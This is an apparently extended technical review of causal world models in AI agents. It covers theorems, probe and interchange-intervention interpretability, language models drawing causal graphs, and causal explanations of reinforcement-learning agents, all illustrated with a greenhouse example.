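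An agent can therefore pursue any goal with the heater and the valve without knowing which way that arrow points. If a technician fixed the air temperature, the agent would need to know the arrow's direction, since only the first graph predicts that this would change the soil. Shorter time steps would help identify the direction, since arrows between steps can only run forward in time. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. They leave open how much of the causal graph an agent needs for new goals alone.

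### Agents that act at random

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its choices if its failure rate is below one half. This wasn't obvious, because some algorithms solve problems more simply by using random numbers.

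With an agent of this kind, the researcher has to see how often it presses each button. If its failure rate is at most 0.1 in the example with ten tries, Cifuentes's inequality implies that it must press B at least 81% of the time when k is 7, and A at least 75% of the time when k is 8, so the switch is still easy to see. At a failure rate of one half, the agent could choose by tossing a fair coin, because it would then succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent whatever the probabilities were. The researcher would then learn nothing from its choices.

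Randomness weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.8, fifty tries and δ = 0.1, the error limit rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't observe the whole state, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Simpler goals are also enough. The goal "at most k successes in fifty tries" combines a huge number of sequences of success and failure, but Cifuentes needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

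### The agent's model and the true one

All these results assume that the agent performs well, which is why they support conclusions about the true environment. If the forecaster's bet had flipped at 0.55, the researcher would have calculated a probability of 0.91. She couldn't tell from the bets alone whether the heater really dries the soil that often or the forecaster is mistaken. To find out, she would have to measure the forecaster's regret, which requires knowing what happens after each intervention.

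Richens and Everitt suggest extracting causal models from systems that control things nobody fully understands, such as the plasma in a fusion reactor. People can often measure how well such a system performs in ordinary operation, but this doesn't establish that it would perform well after every intervention. That limits what they can learn about the world from a capable agent.

To learn what the agent believes, a researcher needs to assume instead that the agent chooses well according to its own model. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm then returns that model, including its mistakes, with the same limits on the error. If the greenhouse agent wrongly believes that the valve wets dry soil 95% of the time, it will press the buttons as if that were true, and the researcher will recover a probability close to 0.95. But this version assumes that the agent has a model. Economists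 have similar theorems that assign beliefs and preferences to anyone who chooses consistently, and Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to fit a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

The researcher could also mistake the agent's preferences for its beliefs. Suppose the forecaster earns two points for correctly predicting dry soil and one for correctly predicting moist soil, and the heater dries the soil with probability 0.6. The agent should bet on "dry" when the probability of dry soil is above one third, so its bet flips at q = 0.556. A researcher who thinks that both bets earn one point would estimate the heater's probability of drying the soil as 0.5/0.556 = 0.9. Poor planning causes a similar problem, because an agent with an accurate model may still choose badly.

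Even with the right utility function, an agent's behaviour shows only what information its choices contain. A long enough table listing an action for every goal would contain the same transition probabilities as an agent that simulates the greenhouse before each decision. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't establish what the agent uses its model for. Finding that out requires looking inside the network.

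### Othello-GPT

A well-known early attempt to do this used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input and predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The probes were accurate, but the network might have contained this information without using it. To test whether the network used it, the researchers changed the activations until a probe predicted a different disc on one square. The network then mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the edited board. As Richens and Everitt note, this worked even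 for board positions outside the training data.

One can draw the result as a causal graph with arrows from the past moves to the squares and from the squares to the predicted moves. The edits tested the second set of arrows. The choice of variables also mattered. The original probes were nonlinear, and linear ones had done badly at telling black discs from white. In 2023, Neel Nanda found that linear probes worked well if they distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

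### Swapping activations between two runs

A more general test for a proposed graph is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts described in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher copies part of the network's activity from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a network inside the greenhouse agent predicts plant growth from the heater and valve settings. A researcher suspects that it works out the temperature and the soil moisture first, as in the original greenhouse equations without the noise:

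```
T = H
M = 0.8V − 0.5T
G = 0.6M + 0.4T
```

She also has a guess about which activations represent the moisture. The test has five steps.

1. Run the network on a base input, such as H = 1 and V = 0. The equations give M = −0.5 and G = 0.1.
2. Run it on a source input, such as H = 0 and V = 1. The equations give M = 0.8 and G = 0.48.
3. Calculate what the equations predict for the base input if M takes its value from the source. The temperature stays at 1, so G = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.88.
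4. Run the network on the base input again, but replace the activations that supposedly represent moisture with the ones from the source run.
5. Compare the network's output with 0.88.

If the output stays at 0.1, the network probably doesn't use those activations to predict growth. If it becomes 0.48, they probably carry the whole prediction and not just the moisture. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's output matches the equations' output. If they match for every pair and every variable, the equations are a causal abstraction of the network. Causal abstraction is closely related to the exact transformations that Rubenstein and colleagues defined for macro-variables.

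A variable may be spread across many neurons, so later versions of the test search for a suitable combination of activations. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and colleagues learn a rotation of the activations that puts each variable on its own set of axes. The researcher still has to propose the graph and its equations, because the method can reject a proposed graph but can't generate one.

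Richens and colleagues see a risk of circular reasoning in using such tests to establish that an agent has a world model. The tests require the agent to respond sensibly when somebody changes a variable in its internal model. The 2024 theorem implies that an agent that responds well to enough interventions must already have a causal model, so requiring this response nearly assumes the conclusion. The problem is smaller for a researcher who only wants to compare two proposed graphs, since either could still fail.

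### When two graphs pass the same test

Both graphs may also pass. Suppose the growth-predicting network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = H and h₂ = V, and outputs 0.1h₁ + 0.48h₂, which is the correct growth for every heater and valve setting. The table compares two sets of equations for this network, one in which warm air dries the soil and one in which it doesn't. The last two rows use the same base and source inputs as before.

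| | Warm air dries the soil | Warm air doesn't affect the soil |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture | M = 0.8V − 0.5T | M = 0.8V |
| Growth | G = 0.6M + 0.4T | G = 0.6M + 0.1T |
| Activations that represent M | 0.8h₂ − 0.5h₁ | 0.8h₂ |
| Growth predicted after the swap | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Network's output after the swap | 0.88 | 0.58 |

In both cases, the researcher keeps h₁ at 1 to hold the temperature fixed. To give M its source value of 0.8, she sets h₂ to 1.625 under the first set of equations and to 1 under the second. The two swaps change the network differently, and each produces the output its own equations predict. The same is true for every other pair of inputs, so she cannot determine from any number of swaps whether the graph should have an arrow from temperature to moisture.

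Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same kind of ambiguity in small trained networks that compute logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, and one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could pass the interchange test on the same network, and a single algorithm could match the network in more than one place.

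In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the researcher may use any function, however complicated, to match activations to variables. A flexible enough function could recover the inputs from the activations, calculate the moisture itself and convert the result into activations that produce the required output. The causal model would then be in the matching function, not the network. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm to language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. Richens and colleagues have a related worry that a trained probe can make it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together.

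Allowing only simple matching functions, such as linear ones, would rule out many of the artificial matches. The success of linear probes on Othello-GPT suggests that networks do sometimes represent variables linearly. But Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how simple the function should be. Linearity also doesn't help in the greenhouse example, where both matches are linear. Requiring each variable to correspond to a single neuron would favour the graph without the arrow, but only because of how this network happens to store its inputs.

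Another response is to test a proposed graph on inputs that weren't used to find the match. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that what a network represents is best studied together with how well the explanation generalises and predicts. Testing on new inputs should expose a matching function that has only memorised the right outputs, but it can't distinguish between the two greenhouse graphs, because both are exactly right for every input.

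Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is only to predict the network's outputs or change them in a controlled way, any graph that passes the relevant tests may be good enough. Both greenhouse graphs correctly imply that one notch on the valve adds 0.48 to predicted growth and one notch on the heater adds 0.1. But a grower who wants to know whether the agent expects warm air to dry the soil would get opposite answers from the two graphs.

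To tell the two graphs apart, a researcher could test the agent on a day when a worker keeps the soil at a fixed moisture. Raising the heat by one notch would then add 0.4 to growth under the first graph, but only 0.1 under the second. If the agent can take the worker into account, its choices will show which effect it has learned, and the researcher could measure that effect by varying the mix of interventions until the agent's choice changes. The two-neuron network has no input for the worker, so its graph should mark the arrow from temperature to moisture as undecided.

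## Causal graphs written by language models

When an agent runs on a language model, a person can ask it for a graph instead of running experiments on its choices and activations. If a grower lists only the names of the greenhouse variables, the model can recall arrows from text about greenhouses. If she also says which variables are correlated and which are independent, it can deduce some arrows. If she gives it control of the heater and the valve, it can look for arrows by experiment. The graph may look the same in all three cases, so a reader needs to know how the model arrived at it.

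### Recalling arrows from variable names

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that recall can work well. According to *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), a survey with later updates, their methods, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, beat existing discovery algorithms at deciding which of two variables affects the other. The language models received the variables' names and descriptions, while the older algorithms worked from measurements. The new methods also answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions correctly, 20 percentage points more than earlier methods.

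Judging whether one variable affects another is easier than drawing a graph. Suppose the grower asks about each of the ten pairs of variables in the greenhouse, and the model answers correctly every time. It will report that the heater affects growth, though it does so only through air temperature. Eight of the ten pairs have an effect, so the graph gets eight arrows instead of five. The extra arrows run from the heater to moisture, from the heater to growth and from the valve to growth. To avoid them, she has to give the model the whole list of variables and ask about direct effects. Asking pair by pair also takes 1,225 questions for fifty variables. *Deep Causal Learning* describes a method that searches outward through the graph instead, so the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

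Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that such successes don't show that a language model understands causes. Someone who has worked with soil may write in a gardening book that warm air dries it. "Warm air" and "dry soil" then occur together in training text about causes, so a model that only reproduces correlations between words can still give the right causal answer. Zečević and colleagues call the process that generates such text a "meta SCM", an SCM whose variables encode causal facts about other SCMs. They conjecture that every such success depends on a meta SCM, though their tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

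*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) reads much the same account more favourably. It accepts that a language model has absorbed patterns of scientific writing and not learned from experiments, but points out that these patterns reflect real causes because the writers understood those causes. Whether the model is reciting hardly matters for a first sketch of a familiar system, but it does matter when the system is unusual. If this greenhouse had a membrane over the soil that stopped evaporation, a reciting model would probably still draw the arrow from temperature to moisture.

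One way to check whether a model is reciting its training data is to ask about causes discovered after its training ended. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chi and colleagues (2024) in which accuracy dropped sharply on such questions. There is less evidence about recall in newer models. High scores on old public benchmarks may also reflect memorized answers.

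### Inferring arrows from stated statistics

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark that uses meaningless variable names to keep models from relying on recall. Each of its more than 200,000 items lists correlations and independences in words, followed by a causal claim. The claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph of the equivalence class.

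In the greenhouse, the independences determine the direction of the arrow between the valve and moisture, so "the valve directly affects moisture" would be valid. They don't determine the direction of the arrow between the heater and temperature, so "the heater directly affects temperature" would be invalid even though it is true.

About 85% of the claims are invalid, so a model could get 85% accuracy by rejecting everything. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. The score is 0 for a model that rejects everything and 100 for a perfect one. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports the results in the table, which come from the original benchmark and from the paper's own tests of two reasoning models. These models write out long chains of intermediate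 steps before they answer.

| Model | Prompting | F1 | Accepted claims that were valid | Valid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 20 | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | Original benchmark | 29 | 21% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One prompt | 65 | 53% | 82% |
| o3-mini | One prompt | 66 | 70% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Four stages | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| o3-mini | Four stages | 84 | 91% | 78% |

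Earlier models had scored high after further training on the benchmark, but apparently because they had learned its phrasing. One small model fell from 95 to 55 when researchers paraphrased the items, and a version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they changed only the variable names.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not train the models further. Their four-stage version of the PC algorithm uses separate prompts to have the model find the lines, find the colliders, orient the remaining lines and judge the claim. A short program passes each result to the next stage. Both models were almost perfect on the first two stages and made most of their mistakes in the last two. Splitting the task also roughly tripled the amount of text each model processed and produced.

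Better models account for only part of the jump from 29 to 66, because even the single prompt listed the steps of the PC algorithm. The new scores are also for the benchmark's original wording, so they don't show that reasoning models can handle paraphrases. Both models date from early 2025, and 2026 models can probably do better. But a model that can run code doesn't need to work through the items by hand, since ordinary software can solve every one exactly. In practice, the harder problem is that real logs don't come with a correct list of independences.

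### Discovering structure by experiment

Developmental psychologists use a machine called a blicket detector to study how people learn causes by acting. The machine turns on when certain objects, called "blickets", are on top of it. The learner tries different objects and has to work out which are blickets and what rule the machine follows. Under an OR rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, while an AND rule requires several at once.

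Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine, and differ only in their equations. The valve and the irrigation tank in the greenhouse follow an AND rule too.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game. The language model has a limited number of steps, and at each one it can put an object on the machine, take one off or leave the room. It then answers questions about each object and the rule, with the record of its tests in the prompt. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably identified OR rules but had trouble with AND rules. This held across model families, sizes and prompts, and performance got worse with more objects.

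The researchers also repeated an experiment that psychologists had done with children and adults. They first presented evidence that the machine followed an AND rule, then described tests of three new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B turned the machine on alone, but A and C together did. Nobody tested C alone. Under an OR rule only C is a blicket, while under an AND rule both A and C are. Four-year-olds used the earlier evidence to infer an AND rule, but adults and language models still leaned towards OR. This bias about equations also produces a wrong graph, because assuming OR leaves out the arrow from A to the machine.

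A follow-up suggests that the best models have mostly overcome the problem. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and 102 adults four objects and let them choose their own tests. The table shows the share of attempts that identified both the rule and the exact set of causal objects.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% (22 of 24) | 100% (24 of 24) |
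| GPT-5-mini | 63% (15 of 24) | 96% (23 of 24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% (10 of 24) | 79% (19 of 24) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% (8 of 24) | 100% (24 of 24) |
| o4-mini | 25% (6 of 24) | 75% (18 of 24) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% (1 of 24) | 46% (11 of 24) |
| Adults | 67% (34 of 51) | 94% (48 of 51) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, and its successful attempts at the AND rule took about as many tests as adults' successful attempts (10.4 and 11.2, respectively). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still trail the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. Each model's 24 attempts are also weaker evidence than they look, because the model tried the same six puzzles four times each, with its random variation set to a minimum.

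Under the AND rule, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests found the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. A person reading an agent's log is like the adults who watched, because they didn't choose the tests either.

Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, found that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard puzzle of either kind. They told the model in the prompt that the rule was either AND or OR, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues mentioned only a hidden rule. That hint may explain some of the improvement.

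Harder machines still caused errors. In one version, the machine followed an AND rule until it had turned on three times, then switched without warning to a rule in which a different object worked alone. Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of these right. In twelve of its fourteen failures, it submitted an answer immediately after the third success, before it could see any sign of the change. In another version, the right objects turned the machine on only 70% of the time, and accuracy was between 73% and 77%. Extra software that guided the model through phases of exploration and checked for broken rules made no reliable difference in this second version. A greenhouse is noisier than either version, and it has variables that nobody can set.

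### Prompts that make models test their guesses

In the 2025 study, GX-Chen and colleagues removed the model's bias towards OR rules by making it consider more hypotheses. They had the model write out many different hypotheses, discarded duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. They then told it to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. In a game with eight objects and enough initial hypotheses, the model did as well with AND rules as with OR rules. Telling it to reason step by step or to reflect on its plan did not remove the bias.

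*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related weakness with a number puzzle. A model sees three numbers that satisfy a hidden rule, guesses the rule and proposes three more numbers to test. If it guesses "even numbers that go up by two" after seeing 2, 4 and 6, testing 8, 10 and 12 would get a "yes" even if the rule were "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 5 and 20 would expose the mistake. Models tended to choose tests that agreed with their guess, and models with a stronger tendency to do this found fewer rules.

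The researchers tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. They told the model either to give examples that were opposite to the last one in some respect or to track both the rule and its complement. Among models that reasoned at length before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among models without such reasoning, average success fell from 19% to 13% with the complement prompt. Further training on transcripts that showed the better habits also improved results on the blicket task.

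### Letting data test the proposed arrows

Hybrid methods use a language model to propose arrows and measurements to check them. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024) notes that recovering a full graph usually requires this kind of combination. One simple version turns the model's opinion into a prior probability p for each arrow and adds it to the score that discovery algorithms already use:

```
evidence for an arrow = gain in log-likelihood − ½ · ln n + ln( p / (1 − p) )
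```

The method keeps the arrow if the total is positive. When p = 0.5, the last term is zero, so whether the method keeps the arrow depends only on the n days of data.

Suppose the language model wrongly assigns a probability of 5% to the arrow from temperature to growth. If the graph already has the arrow from moisture to growth, each day of the greenhouse log adds about 0.11 to the evidence on average, so the data outweigh the prior after about 44 days. Now suppose the model assigns 95% to an arrow from the valve to air temperature because it was trained on a lot of text about evaporation cooling the air, an effect that is absent in this greenhouse. A false arrow improves the fit by about 0.5 on average however long the log is, and only the slowly growing penalty counts against it. The total doesn't turn negative until about 980 days, or nearly three years. Removing a plausible but false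 arrow therefore takes much more data than adding a real one that the model overlooked.

More data can't correct some errors. If the language model rules out an arrow completely, p is zero and no amount of data can restore it. If the data can't determine an arrow's direction, as with the line between heater and temperature, the direction depends on the prior. A language model will almost certainly get this one right, because the effect of heaters is common knowledge. But if it gets such a direction wrong, the measurements can't be used to detect the mistake, and these are the arrows where people most need its help. The prior may also double-count evidence, for instance if the model learned an arrow from a published analysis of the same data.

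Using a language model to choose experiments, as *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* does, seems less risky, because a bad proposal wastes an experiment instead of adding a false arrow. The graph can still omit influences, since the model may never propose testing one that text doesn't mention. The hypothesis lists in the blicket game have the same limitation. Eight objects and two rules give 512 possible explanations, and the agent can't confirm one it never lists. With any method, marking each arrow "from text", "from the log" or "from an experiment" would show readers which ones to question.

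### Whether the stated graph matches the model's predictions

A language model that draws a causal graph might not use it for anything else. It might leave out an arrow from the heater to the soil and still predict, in another conversation, that the heater will dry the soil. There seems to be no established test that compares the arrows in a current model's own graph with its predictions under interventions.

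The closest studies give the model a causal graph instead of asking it to write one. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) described two independent causes of one effect to four models and asked how likely each variable was, given the others. The effect is a collider, so once it has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. GPT-4o and Claude made this inference, called explaining away, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. All four models, like the people in the study, treated the two causes as somewhat related even without evidence about the effect, although Claude did so least.

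*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models and 11 kinds of judgment. Most didn't have the typical human biases on these problems, and a small, readable model could summarise their answers well. People seemed to allow for causes the question hadn't mentioned, whereas most language models followed the stated graph more strictly. These results suggest that a good model can reason from a graph somebody provides, but they don't establish that a graph it writes describes how it makes predictions.

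Jhaveri and colleagues checked something similar in the number puzzle and found that the rule a model states generally reflects the hypothesis it is using. Their result concerns one guess about three numbers, while a causal graph contains many more claims.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher asks the model for a graph of the greenhouse, then starts a new conversation without the graph. For each ordered pair of variables X and Y, she asks for two forecasts of Y, changing X and holding all the other variables fixed. The forecasts should differ if the graph has an arrow from X to Y and agree if it doesn't. Five variables give twenty pairs, so one round takes forty forecasts. She would have to repeat each question because a model's answers vary. She would also have to try several values for the fixed variables, because some arrows, such as the one from the valve to moisture,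 matter only in certain conditions.

This test only checks whether the graph and the forecasts agree, so a model could pass it even if both were wrong about the greenhouse. The model might also act on something other than the graph or the forecasts. If it draws no arrow from temperature to moisture but opens the valve further on warm days, it may be using knowledge that it left out of the graph, or just following common gardening advice. To find out which, the researcher could describe a greenhouse with a membrane that stops evaporation and see whether the model still opens the valve further when the air warms.

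## Explaining an agent's actions from a causal graph

Suppose the greenhouse agent has stopped setting its controls at random and has learned to maximise plant growth. Each day it may turn one control up by one notch. Today it opened the valve, and the grower asks why it didn't turn up the heater instead. With the graph and its equations, she can calculate what each choice would change:

| Action | Air temperature | Soil moisture | Growth |
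|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve by one notch | 0 | +0.8 | +0.48 |
| Turn up the heater by one notch | +1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

A short answer would be "Opening the valve adds 0.48 to growth by wetting the soil. The heater would add only 0.1, because warm air also dries the soil."

This is a good reason to open the valve, but it may not be why the agent opened it. The calculation would have produced the same explanation if the agent had chosen the valve at random.

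### Attaching actions to arrows

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presents an early system that answers such questions automatically. It explains the actions of "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without explicitly learning how their environment works. Because these agents don't supply a causal model, a person draws the DAG, and the system fits the equations by regression to the agent's experience during training.

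The result is an action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that influences it. In the greenhouse, "open the valve" would label an arrow into soil moisture, and the system would update the soil moisture equation for that action only with data from days when the agent opened the valve.

The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the system follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow more army units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. A complete explanation lists every variable on the chain, while a "minimally complete" one keeps only the variable that the action changes, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.

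For a "why not" question, the system uses the equations to estimate when the other action would have been better, and reports only how those conditions differ from the actual situation. When someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks, for example, the system compares the one depot the agent has with the three it should have before building them. The answer is that the agent needs more depots in order to destroy more of the enemy's forces.

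Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, divided into four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing and could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
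| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", people averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 with none. The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both non-causal conditions, but the more detailed ones did not.

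Participants also rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher, on five-point scales, than the lists of relevant variables for being complete, sufficient and satisfying, but didn't report significantly better understanding. None of the four measures of trust improved significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, good explanations of its actions shouldn't have made people trust it more.

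In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers conceded that their equations describe the environment and not the agent's policy. The explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, rather than why the agent chose it. To get closer to the agent's reasons, they trained a small decision tree to imitate its choices. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six test environments, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point in a lunar landing task to 19 in a task of driving a car up a hill.

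The method then uses the causal graph to filter the tree's reasons, keeping only variables on the causal chain from the action to the reward. This makes explanations shorter and more sensible, but it could also remove the real reason. If the greenhouse agent had learned to open the valve whenever the wall clock showed noon, the tree might show this, but the filter would remove the clock because it has no effect on growth.

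The follow-up also included a study of 90 people in three game scenarios. The original causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation in only one scenario (53% correct against 38%), and only on one of the two statistical tests. The new explanations, which also mentioned a later action that the current action makes possible, led to better predictions than no explanation in all three scenarios. The benefit of the original method looks less certain than the first study suggested.

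### Learning the graph from the agent's experience

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removed the need for a hand-drawn graph. Its method finds each next-step variable's parents among the current variables and actions, using much the same test as causal dynamics learning.

The method then trains a neural network to predict each variable from its parents. For each action, the network gives every parent state variable an attention weight that determines how much it contributes to the prediction. These weights and a weight for the action add up to 1. Ignoring parents with low weights turns the single graph into an action influence model, with a different set of arrows for each action. The researchers don't have to split the data by action, so rare actions need less data.

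The weights depend on the action but not on the state. In the greenhouse, the arrows for "open the valve" would look the same whether the irrigation tank was full or empty. A low weight can also multiply a large contribution, so ignoring low weights could remove a variable that matters.

To explain an action, the system simulates the next few steps with the learned model and the agent's policy, then highlights every path from the current state to a reward. In one StarCraft II example, an agent earns a point for each marine it trains. It builds supply depots, raising their number from 7 to 11. Its barracks then increase from 1 to 6, and by the fourth step it has six marines. The minimally complete explanation is that building depots eventually leads to six marines. This omits the barracks, which a beginner would probably need to know about.

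Yu and colleagues checked the causal graph's arrows in an artificial environment with misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when they learned a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when they used attention without a causal graph.

The graphs for the more realistic tasks had gaps. In the marine task, the graph had no arrow from workers to money, although experienced players know that more workers bring in more money. The researchers attribute this to the agent having explored too little. In a lunar landing task, the graph had no arrows into the variable for whether the lander had come to rest. The researchers again blame a lack of relevant experience, but also conclude that coming to rest was not important to the agent. This second conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent may value an outcome it has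 rarely reached.

Yu and colleagues also argue that explanations are more faithful when the agent was trained with the same model used to explain it. In their experiments, agents trained on data simulated by the causal model did about as well as agents trained with denser models that nobody could read, which shows that the causal model contains enough information to learn from. But the policy is a separate neural network, and nothing requires it to use the model to choose an action. A person must also supply the variables. For the marine task, the researchers replaced hundreds of game variables with six.

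### CausalXRL

Labelling arrows with actions works poorly when an agent controls many units at once, because no single action accounts for a change in the game. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) therefore uses graphs without action labels. Its main example is the small strategy game MicroRTS, and the graph's nodes are expert-chosen features of the game, such as the number of allied workers or enemy barracks.

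For every ordered pair of features, CausalXRL predicts how feature i will change from the current value of feature j and all the other features. It makes the predictions with Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. It then estimates the effect of j in each recorded state by comparing two predictions:

```
effect of j on i = f(j = 1, other features) − f(j = 0, other features)
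```

For numerical features, 0 means the average value and 1 means one standard deviation above it. The graph has an arrow from j to i if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. The same calculation for a single state gives a "local" graph, whose arrows also have strengths.

This rule is meant to avoid false arrows, but it can miss effects that are absent in some states. If the irrigation tank were empty on 5% of days, the valve would have no effect on those days, and the greenhouse graph could lose its arrow from the valve to the soil. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more flexible version that groups similar states and draws an arrow if the effect is consistent within any group. Both versions assume that the features include every common cause.

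The arrows can also mix the environment's mechanisms with the agent's habits. The MicroRTS graph has nodes for units but none for the agent's orders. If a graph of the greenhouse similarly left out the valve, it would have no arrow from temperature to moisture when learned under the earlier agent, which kept the soil moisture steady. The graph would be correct under that agent, but a grower might conclude from it that warm air doesn't dry soil.

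Some of the graphs contain loops. In one graph, more Heavy units (strong close-range fighters) lead to fewer Ranged units and vice versa, so the graph is not a DAG and the earlier cautions about feedback apply. Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a trade-off in what the agent produces. The loop disappeared when they raised the threshold from a 95% to a 99% interval, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

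In MicroRTS, bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavy units, so the game's rules provide a check on some other arrows. The graph had arrows from allied bases to allied workers and from enemy barracks to enemy Heavy units with a 90% interval, but not with the method's default of 95%. The researchers compared CausalXRL with two established discovery algorithms, PC and FCI (a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes), but only on speed. In a version of the game called MicroRTS-Lite, CausalXRL took 0.5 seconds, PC took 20.9 and FCI took 7.4. The researchers didn't measure how many arrows each algorithm got right against a known graph.

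#### Predicting the agent's actions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the graphs match agents' behaviour by adding the action as a node and predicting it from its parents. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
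| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL did best in every environment except CartPole, the simplest one. But its advantage may not come from the causal graph. CausalXRL combines many trees, which often predict better than one, and the comparison doesn't include a model that combines trees without using a graph. Its predictions also use some features that the graph doesn't identify as causes. The test covered only states in which the graph had an arrow into the action, so the scores don't reflect cases where the graph offered no explanation.

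#### The expert study

Eight experienced strategy game players then used CausalXRL to answer questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight answers were correct with the local graph, compared with four of eight without it.

The two conditions differed in more than the graph. Without it, participants could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but with it they couldn't look back. The result therefore compares two sets of tools. The sample is also small. If we treat the sixteen answers as independent, a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. One of the published example questions asked which allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, and participants with the graph could answer it by doing little more than reading an arrow.

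Participants gave the local graphs average ratings of 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5 on measures of trust. These ratings had no comparison group, so they don't contradict the finding by Madumal and colleagues that causal explanations did not significantly increase trust. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons.

### What a match with behaviour shows

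Zhang and colleagues call their graphs "causal surrogates" of the agent's behaviour and don't intend them to recover its internal reasoning. A surrogate is a readable model fitted to reproduce what an agent does. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents imitate a complex model with a simpler one. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it matches the agent.

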